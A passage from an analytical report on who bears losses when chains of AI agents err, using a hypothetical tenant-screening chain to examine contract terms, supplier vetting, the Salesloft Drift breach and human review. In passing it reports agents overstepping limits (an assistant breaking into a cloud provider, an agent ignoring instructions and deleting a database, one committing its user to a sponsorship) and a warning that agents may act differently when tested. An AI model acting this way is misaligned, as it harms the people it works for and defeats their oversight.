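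The third objection is that strict liability *treats careful and careless companies alike*, so neither has a reason to invest in testing. Some members replied that careful companies also chose to release agents they knew to be unpredictable. A better reply is that the careful company would pay less overall, because it would owe the same for each mistake but make fewer of them. If L's rechecks prevented eighty mix-ups a year, its bill would fall from 200,000 to 40,000 euros. The objection is stronger when a company has to pay for mistakes it cannot prevent, which is why it matters who pays first.

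C still has no reason to improve its matching rule until it has to pay for the harm. For that, each company needs a right to recover the money from the next, as well as records of the mistake. The group expected companies with more bargaining power to use their contract terms to push losses onto smaller ones, whichever liability rule applied. L could therefore owe the applicants 200,000 euros after signing away most of its claim against A.

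## Dividing the loss by contract

Companies that deal with each other can agree in advance who will bear a loss. L has a contract with A, and A has one with B. B may have one with C, even if it consists only of standard terms that B's agent accepted on first contact. Once L has paid the refused applicants, these contracts largely determine how much it recovers.

Most of the terms in these contracts are much older than AI. They work well when the customer can inspect the supplier's work, at least after something has gone wrong, and less well when the customer can't.

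### What suppliers promise about the work

A *warranty* is a promise that a product or service has a certain quality. If it lacks that quality, the customer can claim damages. A *disclaimer* removes warranties, including those the law would otherwise add to the contract, such as a warranty that the product is fit for its purpose.

Companies that supply language models promise little. In its business agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warrants only that its services will broadly match their documentation, and does not guarantee accurate output. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the services and their output "as is", and must judge whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. If A built its assistant on either company's model, it received no promise of accuracy to pass on to L.

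L could still ask A for a warranty of its own. If A promised that its suppliers would use reasonable skill, L would have to show that C's matching rule was careless to prove a breach, which would be hard because L has never heard of C. A promise about results is more useful because L can test it without inspecting any agent. For example, A could warrant that fewer than one refusal in a hundred is based on another person's record. At the present rate of one in fifteen, a recheck of 150 refusals should find about ten mix-ups, but the warranty would allow at most one.

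### Who answers for an agent's actions

Suppliers' published terms generally make the customer responsible for what an agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are the most explicit. Under their section on "dots" (the company's personal agents) and similar features, the user decides what access and instructions to give the agent and is responsible for what it does, shares and buys. The user must also supervise it as closely as the task requires, including by reviewing its actions and messages.

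Anthropic holds business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and consumers responsible for all actions taken through Claude. xAI, which makes the Grok models, holds business customers responsible for any action that they or their permitted users take in their accounts. A customer could try to argue that xAI's wording does not cover something an agent did without being asked, but OpenAI's wording rules out that argument.

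This rule makes sense because the supplier cannot know whether a user has given an agent twenty euros to spend or the login to a company's bank account. The rule is harder to defend when an agent disregards its instructions. In IMDA's hypothetical case, Alice had told her assistant to ask before doing anything high-impact, but it broke into a cloud provider while she slept. Under a clause like OpenAI's, she could not easily pass the blame to the supplier, although the supplier had far more influence than she did over whether the agent obeyed.

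People who connect third-party apps to ChatGPT also do so at their own risk, and OpenAI does not verify the apps. Developers accept OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, but that agreement is between them and OpenAI, so a user harmed by an app has to rely on the app's own terms. OpenAI tells users to enable only apps they know and trust, but users cannot follow that advice when an agent picks the supplier at run time.

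### How much a claim is worth

Even if L proves that A broke its contract, a *liability cap* may limit what L can recover. Anthropic and its business customers each cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and the cap applies even to negligence and defective products. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has the same limit but lifts it for gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. A newer version of the agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's version for US government buyers, which the government approved in April 2026, still has the twelve-month cap.

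Liability limits are lower for experimental features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for a beta service at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Suppliers often release new agent features as betas, so these lower limits may apply to the agents that have been tested least.

A cap based on fees may have little to do with the harm a service can cause. A wrong result from a cheap records search can make somebody lose their home. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence is little help to a customer when the agent is opaque, because the customer would need to know how the supplier worked to show that it was grossly negligent.

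Most suppliers also exclude *indirect loss*. Courts generally treat a loss as direct if it follows naturally from the breach, and as indirect if it depends on the customer's special circumstances. Anthropic's exclusion also lists lost profits, lost business and lost data. A could argue that the compensation L pays to applicants is an indirect loss. C has a stronger argument, because the request its agent received did not show that it was made for a letting company. L can avoid this dispute with A if their contract states that compensation to applicants counts as direct loss, but L cannot add that term to B's contract with C.

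An *indemnity* is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party, usually including legal costs. Anthropic and OpenAI exempt indemnities from their liability caps, which makes them the most valuable promises in these contracts, but the indemnities they give customers cover only intellectual property claims. Anthropic will defend a customer sued for copyright infringement over Claude's output, but not if the claim arises because the customer combined that output with another company's technology, as companies in a delegation chain routinely do.

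OpenAI's customers give it a broader indemnity than it gives them. If a refused applicant sued OpenAI because A's assistant ran on OpenAI's model, A would have to cover the claim, since it concerned A's own software. The US government's version of the terms omits this duty. US law generally forbids federal agencies to promise open-ended indemnities, so OpenAI probably had to drop the duty to get their business. The government version also removes the liability cap for fraud and for deaths or injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence.

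L should ask A for an indemnity against any applicant's claim that a refusal was based on someone else's record, regardless of who caused the mix-up. If the indemnity covered only A's own mistakes, A could refuse to pay until L had traced the error, and L cannot trace errors beyond A.

### Reaching the companies further down

A *flow-down clause* requires a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. L could require A to make B check whose record it has received, and to make B impose a duty of accuracy on C. But L cannot see whether B did so. If B forgot, L has no contract with B to enforce, and its claim against A for breaking the flow-down clause is limited by A's liability cap.

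Dividing the loss by contract is harder when software chooses suppliers at run time. Tomašev and colleagues note that A2A has no built-in way for two agents to negotiate the scope, cost and liability of a task before it starts, and they consider free-text bargaining between agents too brittle to rely on. B could solve this by letting its agent use only companies that have already signed B's terms.

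Contracts often pass restrictions on to the customer. An older set of AI terms from IPsoft, which sells business automation software, requires customers to follow the rules of model makers such as Google and Anthropic but gives them no claim against those companies. The terms also extend the disclaimers and liability limits in IPsoft's main contract to the AI features.

A clause requiring *consent to sub-delegation* gives the customer a say in who does the work. Under Anthropic's terms, neither side may delegate its obligations without the other's written consent, with exceptions for Anthropic's affiliates and the sale of its business. Even a permitted delegation does not release the original party. But a company that sends part of a task to another company's agent can argue that it kept its obligation and only bought help. L's contract with A should therefore name the act L wants to control,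 such as sending an applicant's details to any company that L hasn't approved. L would still struggle to detect a breach, because the recommendation it receives looks the same whether or not C was involved.

An *audit right* lets the customer inspect a supplier or receive an inspector's report. OpenAI's business customers can ask once a year for a copy of its latest independent audit reports. These concern security controls, so A would not learn from them how often the model confuses two people with the same name. A company can also grant audit rights only over itself, so A cannot give L permission to inspect C.

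A *notice clause* obliges a supplier to report errors, security incidents or changes. It works only if the supplier knows about the event, so it wouldn't help with C's mix-ups, which C doesn't know about. The clause also has to cover the relevant events. OpenAI notifies business customers when an update materially reduces what a service can do, and they have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that made B's agent slightly more willing to accept doubtful records wouldn't remove any function, so OpenAI might not have to report it.

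### Who pays the €400,000

Suppose fifty of the hundred wrongly refused applicants bring claims in one year, and each recovers €8,000 from L. This is more than the €2,000 assumed earlier because they now also claim for distress and legal costs. L owes €400,000 in total.

L pays A €60,000 a year, A pays B €20,000 and B pays C €5,000. Each contract caps liability at one year's fees. L recovers €60,000 of its €400,000 loss from A and bears the other €340,000. A recovers €20,000 from B, and B recovers €5,000 from C, which made all the mistakes but bears one eightieth of the loss.

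The first row of this table shows that result, and the others show what happens when the terms change:

| Terms | L bears | A bears | B bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cap is one year's fees | €340,000 | €40,000 | €15,000 | €5,000 |
| Every cap is five years' fees | €100,000 | €200,000 | €75,000 | €25,000 |
| Only C's cap rises, to €400,000 | €340,000 | €40,000 | €0 | €20,000 |
| Every cap rises to €400,000 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €400,000 |
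| One-year caps, and C promises L up to €100,000 | €240,000 | €40,000 | €15,000 | €105,000 |

Raising every cap to five years' fees helps L a great deal. But it leaves A with half of the loss, even though A had no more control over C's matching rule than L did. Raising C's cap alone changes almost nothing, because B can claim from C only what B has lost, and B's cap limits that loss to €20,000. The chain of claims can therefore pass no more to C than the smallest cap between L and C.

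If every cap rises to €400,000, the contracts make C liable for the whole loss. But C earns €5,000 a year from this work, so it would need eighty years of that income to pay one year's claims. Unless C has other income or insurance, it will go bankrupt and B will bear whatever C cannot pay.

A direct promise from C to L avoids the smaller caps in between. L and C have no reason to meet while an application is in progress, so they would have to arrange this earlier. L could require A and B to use only records companies that have signed a short promise to compensate L for mix-ups, up to €100,000 a year. C would charge more for this, or buy insurance, but it could also reduce the cost of the promise by comparing first names and past addresses. Under the original caps, mix-ups cost C at most a year's fees from B, however many there are.

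Under the original terms, L bears €340,000, and by the earlier estimate it could recheck all 1,500 refusals for €60,000. The caps thus give L a strong reason to catch the mistakes. But it would have to pay people to repeat part of the work, even though C could prevent many of the mix-ups with a better rule.

The table also assumes that every claim succeeds. L must prove that A broke its contract, A must prove the same about B, and B about C, perhaps under different laws. If A's model maker is Anthropic and A makes a claim against it, the terms require European customers to arbitrate in Dublin and most others in San Francisco. The arbitrator need not agree with the court that heard L's claim.

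*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal from the company Evolutionairy AI, focuses on this problem of proof. Escrow, insurance and compensation all depend on somebody determining what an agent was supposed to do, whether it did it and who caused any failure. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue that A2A and the main payment protocols for agents do not produce that finding. They propose that the parties sign a machine-readable statement of each task before it begins, listing what counts as success and what evidence would prove it. Several checkers, human or software, then assess the evidence. Any significant payment requires evidence at least as strong as the parties agreed to accept.

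B and C could use such a statement to require that every record match the applicant's name, date of birth and at least one past address. The evidence is the weak point because the agent that did the work assembles it. Outside services can add items directly, but in a mix-up, the applicant, who is not involved in the exchange, may be the only person who can tell that the record is wrong.

### Liability firebreaks

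Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks* to stop responsibility from fading along a chain of agents. A firebreak is a point, fixed by contract, at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against the failures of other agents, and the company that runs it would bear that liability.

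With a firebreak at A, L could recover the whole €400,000 from A and leave A to pursue the others. L handles 10,000 applications a year, so the claims average €40 per application. A currently charges €6 and would have to add nearly €40 to that, before any administrative costs or profit. L would do better to recheck the refusals itself.

B could probably offer a firebreak for less, because it is the only company that holds both the applicant's details and C's record. If B could compare them for €1 per application and catch nine mix-ups in ten, claims would fall to about €40,000 a year, or €4 per application. B would then need to charge about €5 per application on top of its present €2, or an extra €50,000 a year. If L instead rechecked every refusal and caught eighty of the hundred mix-ups, it would pay €60,000 for the checks and still face about €80,000 in claims. L should therefore be willing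 to pay for B's promise, even after A adds a charge for passing it on.

B can offer this price only if it knows how often its suppliers make mistakes, and it cannot know this about a company its agent found a second ago. A sensible company would therefore restrict its agent to suppliers it has tested. The main benefit of a firebreak may be that it gives B a financial reason to find out what L cannot.

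But the lowest price may come from a company that has done no such work. A small firm with few assets can promise to cover €400,000 of claims, then close if claims arrive. L would need proof of insurance, a bank guarantee or money held in escrow.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest escrow for agents more generally. A delegate would deposit a bond before starting a task and lose it if the client successfully challenged the work within a set period. In their sample bid, an agent offers a 50-cent bond on a $5 job. A bond of that size may discourage fake bidders but would not compensate an applicant who was refused a flat. The applicant may also take months to learn the reason, and by then the deadline may have passed. Under the proposal, a mistake that surfaces after the deadline would lower the agent's reputation score.

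They also suggest using AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, to give an agent a signed spending limit. This would have helped the man in Yao's example, whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos while he slept. But a spending limit doesn't protect outsiders, because B's agent might spend only 50 cents on a record that costs an applicant €8,000.

Stopping to ask, the other option at a firebreak, suits rare and serious steps. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for drafting an email. A stop before deletion would have protected PocketOS, but only if ordinary code had enforced it, because the agent there ignored its written instructions. In the tenant chain, B's agent might have to stop for every application, and L's officer would soon approve the requests without reading them. Each approval would also help A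 and B, who could say that L had agreed to use C.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good, leaving poorer users with agents that nobody takes responsibility for. They would require a minimum level of reliability for everyone. Another difficulty in the tenant chain is that L decides whether to pay for the firebreak, but an applicant suffers if there isn't one. Unless the law makes L compensate applicants, L has little reason to spend the €50,000.

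### What contracts cannot settle

A contract normally binds only the companies that signed it, a rule that lawyers call *privity*. The applicant is therefore not bound by A's liability cap, but normally cannot enforce A's promises to L. IMDA's group treats this as the main limit on contract law for agents. Some legal systems, including those of England and Singapore, let the parties give an outsider the right to enforce a term. L could require each records company to make its promise directly to applicants, although few companies would do so voluntarily.

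Contracts can also indirectly weaken the position of someone who isn't a party to them. When judges in Singapore decide whether a company owed somebody a duty of care, they may consider how the companies involved had divided the risk among themselves, so contracts that the claimant never saw could count against a negligence claim.

Terms also depend on who has more bargaining power. In an example from IMDA's group, a company's agents buy goods all week, but a person reviews the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within seven days. A large retailer could probably get that from its suppliers, but a corner shop would have to accept the standard terms. To keep disclaimers from pushing every risk onto users, the group suggests that developers explain an agent's limits in language users understand and not advertise reliability while disclaiming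 it in the small print.

Unfair-terms law limits the terms stronger parties can impose. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which also applies in Singapore, a business cannot exclude or cap its liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. It can limit liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. When a term caps liability, judges consider the resources the business could expect to have and whether it could have bought insurance. C would find it harder to defend a €5,000 cap if insurance against mix-ups were cheap and widely available.

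The EU's directive on unfair terms protects only consumers. A standard term does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it makes the parties' rights and duties heavily unbalanced to the consumer's disadvantage. Alice could use this rule against the company that sold her the assistant, but L could not use it against A. Some countries go further. German courts, for example, also review standard terms between businesses. EU product liability law is stricter and bars any contract from reducing what an injured person can claim.

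The EU's AI Act regulates some of these contracts. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The rule exempts most free, open-source components, but not general-purpose AI models. It was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a later date may apply.

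The same article can change who counts as the provider. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another AI system for a high-risk use. If A built its assistant on a general-purpose model and L used the assistant to assess applicants' creditworthiness, which A had never intended, L could become the provider. The original provider must then cooperate and share information with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

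If B's agent counts as high-risk, Article 25 makes it hard for the agent to choose suppliers freely at run time. B would need a written agreement with C before using C's records, so in practice the agent could choose only from companies that had already signed one. An investigator could then find C's name in the agreement.

The agreement that Article 25 requires covers information, not money, so B and C could comply and still cap C's liability at €5,000. The article also protects trade secrets, so C might give B its test results but refuse to show how its matching rule works.

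## Vetting and monitoring suppliers that cannot be audited

A company that can recover only part of a loss by contract has good reason to prevent the loss. It can check suppliers before hiring them and keep checking afterwards, which risk managers call *third-party risk management*. They call a supplier a third party and that supplier's own supplier, with whom the customer has no contract, a *fourth party*. For L, A is a third party, B is a fourth party, and C is one step further away.

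### What regulators expect of banks

Banks vet and monitor suppliers most strictly, because regulators inspect how they do it. In June 2023, the US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) jointly issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. Under this guidance, a bank that uses a supplier remains responsible for operating as safely and lawfully as if its own staff did the work.

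The guidance is not law, but examiners consider their findings when they rate a bank. It defines third-party relationships broadly enough to include those with neither a contract nor payment. A bank may therefore have a relationship to manage as soon as its agent contacts another company's agent.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has bound banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, and its Article 28 leaves them fully responsible for what they outsource. A firm must keep a register of all its contracts for information technology services, as Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting* (2026) explains. Article 30 lists what those contracts must contain, including whether the supplier may subcontract, where it processes data, what level of service it promises and when the customer may end the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the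 contract must also give the customer the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period in which to leave.

More detailed rules on subcontractors require the main supplier to keep a critical service running along the whole chain even if a subcontractor fails, according to PayTechLaw's *The new DORA RTS SUB is here*. But the European Commission removed a draft article that would have required contracts to identify the chain of subcontractors and keep the list up to date, according to Bird & Bird's *Final RTS on Subcontracting under DORA has been published*. A bank still needs those names for its register, so it has to negotiate for them.

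On 17 April 2026 the American agencies replaced their guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. The new guidance discusses models bought from vendors, but the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it also excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that buys an agent therefore has to rely mainly on the 2023 guidance about suppliers. When the Consumer Bankers Association (2026) and three other groups recommended changes to third-party risk management in May, they still cited that guidance.

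In June the agencies also removed references to reputational risk from a range of joint documents, according to Goodwin's *FDIC, OCC, and Federal Reserve Announce Removal of Reputation Risk* (2026). The European Commission proposed amendments to DORA in November 2025, and Osborne Clarke (2025) marked them up in the text of the law. The register was still compulsory when Vixio described it in March 2026.

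None of these rules binds L, which is not a bank. But L can copy the method.

### The supplier cycle, and where agents break it

The American guidance covers a bank's relationship with a supplier from planning to the end of the contract. The bank starts by ranking its suppliers so that it can focus on the most important ones. An activity may be critical if its failure would expose the bank to significant risk, significantly affect customers, or seriously damage the bank's finances or operations. Tenant screening easily meets the test of significantly affecting customers.

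To rank suppliers, L would need to know who they are and what each one does. L doesn't have C on any list, and a ranking by spending would put C near the bottom, since B pays it €5,000 a year. B's agent could also use the same company to convert a file in the morning and look up an applicant in the afternoon. L should therefore rank tasks rather than suppliers, and apply the strictest checks to any company that supplies records about applicants, however little it charges.

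The next step is *vetting*, which bankers call due diligence. A bank looks at a supplier's finances, experience, security, insurance and subcontractors, and may check whether it can do what it advertises. This can take weeks, but B's agent chooses a supplier in seconds, with little to read except an agent card. Vetting also covers only the product that the bank examined, so if A switches its assistant to a new model the following month, L will have tested only the old version.

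When a supplier won't share information, the agencies advise the bank to write down what it could not find out and consider what risk that creates. They say the bank can then look for other evidence, add its own controls or choose a different supplier. Changing suppliers helps little if all the competitors are just as secretive, so a buyer of opaque agents will mostly depend on other evidence and its own controls.

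The next step is the *contract*, which should set performance measures as well as caps and indemnities. The agencies warn against measures that reward speed or volume at the expense of accuracy. L would make that mistake if it paid A for each application processed. A bank's contract also typically provides for independent audits of the supplier and its relevant subcontractors, and may require the supplier to give notice before it brings in a new subcontractor.

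With agents, L also needs notice of software changes. A could promise to give L ten working days' notice before changing its model, instructions or screening agent, which would leave time to repeat the tests. Urgent security repairs would need an exception. A can keep this promise only while the developer of its model still offers the old version, and only if B makes A a similar promise.

*Monitoring* is difficult when errors are rare. Suppose L rechecked 45 of the 125 applicants it refuses in an average month. It would expect to find three mix-ups, or six if an unannounced update had doubled the error rate. But even without a change, L would find six or more by chance in about one month a year, so one such month would be weak evidence that the error rate had risen.

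L can notice a change sooner by resubmitting a fixed set of test files every week. If a file that has always come back clean leads to a refusal, something in the chain has probably changed. Agents do not always give the same answer twice, so L would first have to run each file several times to learn how much the results normally vary.

The guidance also tells banks to monitor the number and type of customer complaints. This works for late payments and rude staff, but mix-ups seldom produce complaints, so L would learn little from a year with few complaints.

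Last, the bank plans its *exit*. It identifies other suppliers or prepares to do the work itself, and arranges to get its data back and disconnect its systems from the supplier's. Exit can be hard even when an agent can find a new supplier in a second. If B's agent used thirty records companies in a year, all thirty may still hold applicants' details, and L cannot ask them to delete anything unless somebody recorded which companies the agent used.

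L also needs a way to handle its forty or so applications every working day without A. Staff who have only approved recommendations may not remember how to assess an applicant. Processing one day's applications by hand every few months would show whether they still can.

### What guidance on agents adds

Governments have begun to write similar advice for AI agents. In January 2026 IMDA launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, including agents they buy from others. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but the bankers' principle still applies, because organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Bird & Bird,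 *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*).

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is stricter. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the tenant chain, which handles personal data and decides who gets a home. Many companies will ignore that advice because agents save the most work on such tasks, and those companies would need the rest of the guidance even more.

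The agencies recommend a trusted registry of third-party components and an allow list of the tools and versions an agent may use. Agents should not be able to start an unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who granted the authority. The allow list deals with suppliers chosen at run time, and the version numbers are meant to deal with silent updates. For a remote agent, however, the supplier writes the version number on the agent card, so it can replace the model without changing the number.

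The guidance warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious agents under names resembling those of legitimate ones. Both are good reasons not to let B's agent pick a records company from its card alone. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice and recommended that a person review what an agent does, particularly when it deals with other companies' services.

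### How much agent developers disclose

A buyer who wants to vet an agent usually starts with what the developer has published. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded the public information available at the end of 2025 about 30 widely used general-purpose agents. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, eight of them about safety and testing. Across the 30 agents, they found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

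For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four had safety documents about the agent itself. The others had at most documents about the underlying model, which leave out the tools, memory and instructions that turn a model into an agent.

Agents sold to businesses published the least, with 66% of the safety information missing, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Six of the 30 agents supported A2A, and all six were business platforms, so the agents best equipped to join a delegation chain come from the group that publishes least.

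The index covers only public documents, and a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement may see more. It also leaves out specialised products, so a tenant-screening agent like B's would not appear in it. But the developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and they sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. If large developers publish so little about their best-known products, L should not expect much from a small records company.

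Certificates are much easier to find. Staufer and colleagues found at least one compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents. A buyer will therefore often receive evidence that a supplier manages security properly, but no evidence of how often its agent is wrong.

### Substitutes for an audit

L can test the chain without seeing inside it by submitting *planted applicants*, whose correct results it already knows. If L invented ordinary people with ordinary names, it would need many of them, because a mix-up causes a refusal in only one application in a hundred. With 100 tests, L would have a 63% chance of seeing such a refusal, and it would need 300 to reach 95%.

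Tests aimed at a particular weakness are far more efficient. C could agree to add pairs of invented people to its database who share a surname and date of birth, one with unpaid rent and one without. If C matches on those two facts alone, its software cannot tell the two people apart and will return the wrong record about half the time. Ten applications in the names of the people with clean histories would almost certainly reveal the problem without C having to disclose its matching rule. L could also resubmit the details of people whom the chain has already confused with someone else, with their permission, but C may have corrected their records individually, which could hide the problem.

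These tests are weaker if B's agent chooses at run time whether to send an application to C. If it sent only one application in five to C, each test would have a one-in-ten chance of exposing the rule. Ten tests would then find it about 65% of the time, and L would need about thirty to reach 95%. Relying on C's cooperation also weakens the tests, because C would know which names were tests.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents built on language models may behave differently when they are being tested. B's agent, which judges the applicants, might do this, though a simple matching rule couldn't. Planted applications should therefore look like real ones and arrive by the same route, at irregular times. Even then, they can reveal only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to test for.

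*Certificates and assurance reports* rely on an outsider who can look inside. In a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, an auditor tests whether a supplier's controls worked over several months. ISO 27001 is a standard for how a company manages information security. A report on C could reveal that former employees still had access to applicants' data. It would probably not reveal the mix-ups, because returning a stranger's record doesn't necessarily break a security control. SOC 2 has an optional category for whether a system processes data accurately, and L should check whether the report covers it. The American agencies tell banks to consider whether a report's scope is relevant to the work they are buying.

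An independent tester could produce a better report for this purpose by examining C's matching rule in confidence and publishing only its error rate and the version tested. C could keep its trade secrets, and letting companies could share the cost, much as the guidance lets banks pool their checks. The figure would be out of date as soon as C changed the rule, and it would not cover the other companies B's agent might choose.

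*Duplicate suppliers* can catch individual mistakes before they do harm. C charges B 50 cents per record, so a second company at the same price would supply records on all 1,500 refused applicants for €750 a year. Suppose the second company also confuses one person in a hundred, but its mistakes are independent of C's. Its records would then differ from C's in about 99 of the 100 mix-ups and about 14 of the other 1,400 cases. Rechecking those 113 files at €40 each would cost about €4,500. The total would be a little over €5,000, compared with €60,000 for rechecking every refusal. B would have to compare the records, because neither A nor L sees C's.

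The real result would be worse, since a common name is likely to confuse both companies. If they matched on surname and date of birth and searched the same court records, the second would repeat all of C's mistakes. L should ask how each company matches people and where it gets its data. Duplicate AI agents can share a weakness in the same way. Nearly all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so two competing products may well run on the same family.

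*Limits on what an agent may access or do* reduce the damage from undetected failures, though they don't help detect them. B's agent does not need to send C an applicant's bank statements, and A's assistant does not need permission to send refusal letters by itself. But limits can go too far. If L withheld past addresses to protect applicants' privacy, C could not use those addresses to tell two people apart.

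### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 thieves gained access to the data of more than 700 organisations through one supplier's AI product. The product, a chatbot called Drift, answers visitors on corporate websites and is owned by the American company Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they kept their own customer records. The connection used an OAuth token, which lets one program access another without a password.

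Between March and June, long before the theft, an intruder had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft stored its code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft still had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the attack (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft of Salesforce data to between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft announced a "security issue" that day and asked customers to reconnect Drift, but did not tell them that tokens had been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google warned the public on 26 August and two days later extended the warning to every token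 stored in or connected to Drift.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published an unusually detailed account of the theft (Cloudflare, 2025). The thieves entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August, three days after Salesloft cancelled the tokens. It later found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all.

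A bank or a letting company should rank suppliers by what they can access as well as by the importance of their work. A company can manage without a chatbot on its website, so a ranking by importance alone would have put Drift low on the list, even though its access made it dangerous.

Vetting based on the supplier's documents might not have revealed the danger either. Salesloft's *Security & Compliance* page lists annual SOC 2 Type 2 examinations of Drift, an ISO 27001 certificate, outside security tests and a policy of giving staff only the access they need. Auditors examine a past period, so even a clean report cannot rule out a later break-in.

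Cloudflare had the best chance of noticing the theft through its own monitoring. The thieves used a legitimate token, but for five days they ran unusual searches from an outside address. A person could hardly have reacted quickly enough to stop the final export, but an automatic limit on how much Drift could copy might have stopped it. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each connected product as little access as possible, restrict the addresses it can connect from and watch for large exports.

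Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's products, then restored the others on 7 September but left Drift switched off, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations Except Drift Following Hacks*. Customers with no other way to handle enquiries from their websites had to find one immediately.

Drift's chatbot did not have to make a mistake for any of this to happen. The breach therefore tests how companies manage a supplier's access, but not how well they can judge an agent's work, and the substitutes for an audit perform differently in the two cases:

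| Substitute | C's mix-ups | The Drift theft |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Likely to find them, if the tests reach C | Useless, because the chatbot could answer correctly throughout |
| Certificates and security reports | Unlikely to find them | Relevant, but can miss a recent break-in |
| A second supplier | Catches those the two companies do not share | Adds another set of tokens to steal, but makes it easier to leave |
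| Limits on access | No help | Would have reduced what the thieves could take |

Cloudflare accepted the bankers' principle without a regulator imposing it. It wrote that it was responsible for the tools it chose, and apologised to its customers.

The breach also affected AppFolio, which makes software for property managers. AppFolio (2025) notified Iowa's attorney general that it had learned of the breach on 22 August and disabled its Salesloft connections. In October, plaintiffs in a proposed class action accused AppFolio and Salesloft of exposing the personal information of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with AppFolio's real-estate customers (Caulder, 2025, *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*). Like L's applicants, these people had dealt with a property company and not with its software suppliers. But they could find out whom to sue because AppFolio's notice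 named Salesloft, whereas an applicant whom C has confused with a stranger receives no such notice.

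## Making human review count when a component cannot be checked

Vetting suppliers reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them, so companies that use opaque agents often have a person approve the result. At L, that person is the officer who signs about six refusals every working day. The officer sees the result from B's agent as A's assistant presents it, and never sees C's record.

### What a reviewer needs

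A person's review can reliably stop a mistake only under four conditions:

- *Relevant information*: the reviewer sees something that would look different if the agent had made this mistake.
- *Time and skill*: the reviewer can study it properly and knows what a mistake looks like.
- *Power*: the reviewer can change the outcome, and doing so does not count against them at work.
- *Independent evidence*: some of what the reviewer sees comes from a source other than the agent.

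L's officer has the power to stop a refusal and, at six files a day, enough time to think about it. But time and training don't help the officer tell a refusal caused by a stranger's unpaid rent from one caused by the applicant's own, because the two look the same. Asking B's agent for more detail might not help either, since it could give the correct date, amount and court for somebody else's debt. To catch the mistake, the officer would have to compare the record with something the agents did not produce, such as the past addresses on the applicant's form.

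Mao and colleagues argue that accountability must rest with at least one party who has both decisive control over an outcome and an informed understanding of it. Nobody in the tenant chain has both, because the officer can stop a refusal but cannot see the record, and B can see the record but does not decide who gets the flat.

### What the officer's signature catches

Suppose the officer is uneasy about signing everything and overturns 5% of the 1,500 refusals. Nothing in the files separates the 100 wrong refusals from the 1,400 right ones, so the officer is in effect choosing at random. On average, the 75 overturned refusals include 5 wrong ones and 70 right ones.

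Now suppose a clerk or a simple program compares every record with the applicant's full name and past addresses. If this identity check finds 80% of the mix-ups and wrongly flags 2% of the other cases, it catches 80 mix-ups and flags 28 of the 1,400 correct refusals.

| Review | Mix-ups caught | Correct refusals reversed or flagged | Mix-ups missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
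| Officer overturns 5% at random | 5 | 70 | 95 |
| Two officers in turn each overturn 5% at random | 10 | 137 | 90 |
| Officer overturns half at random | 50 | 700 | 50 |
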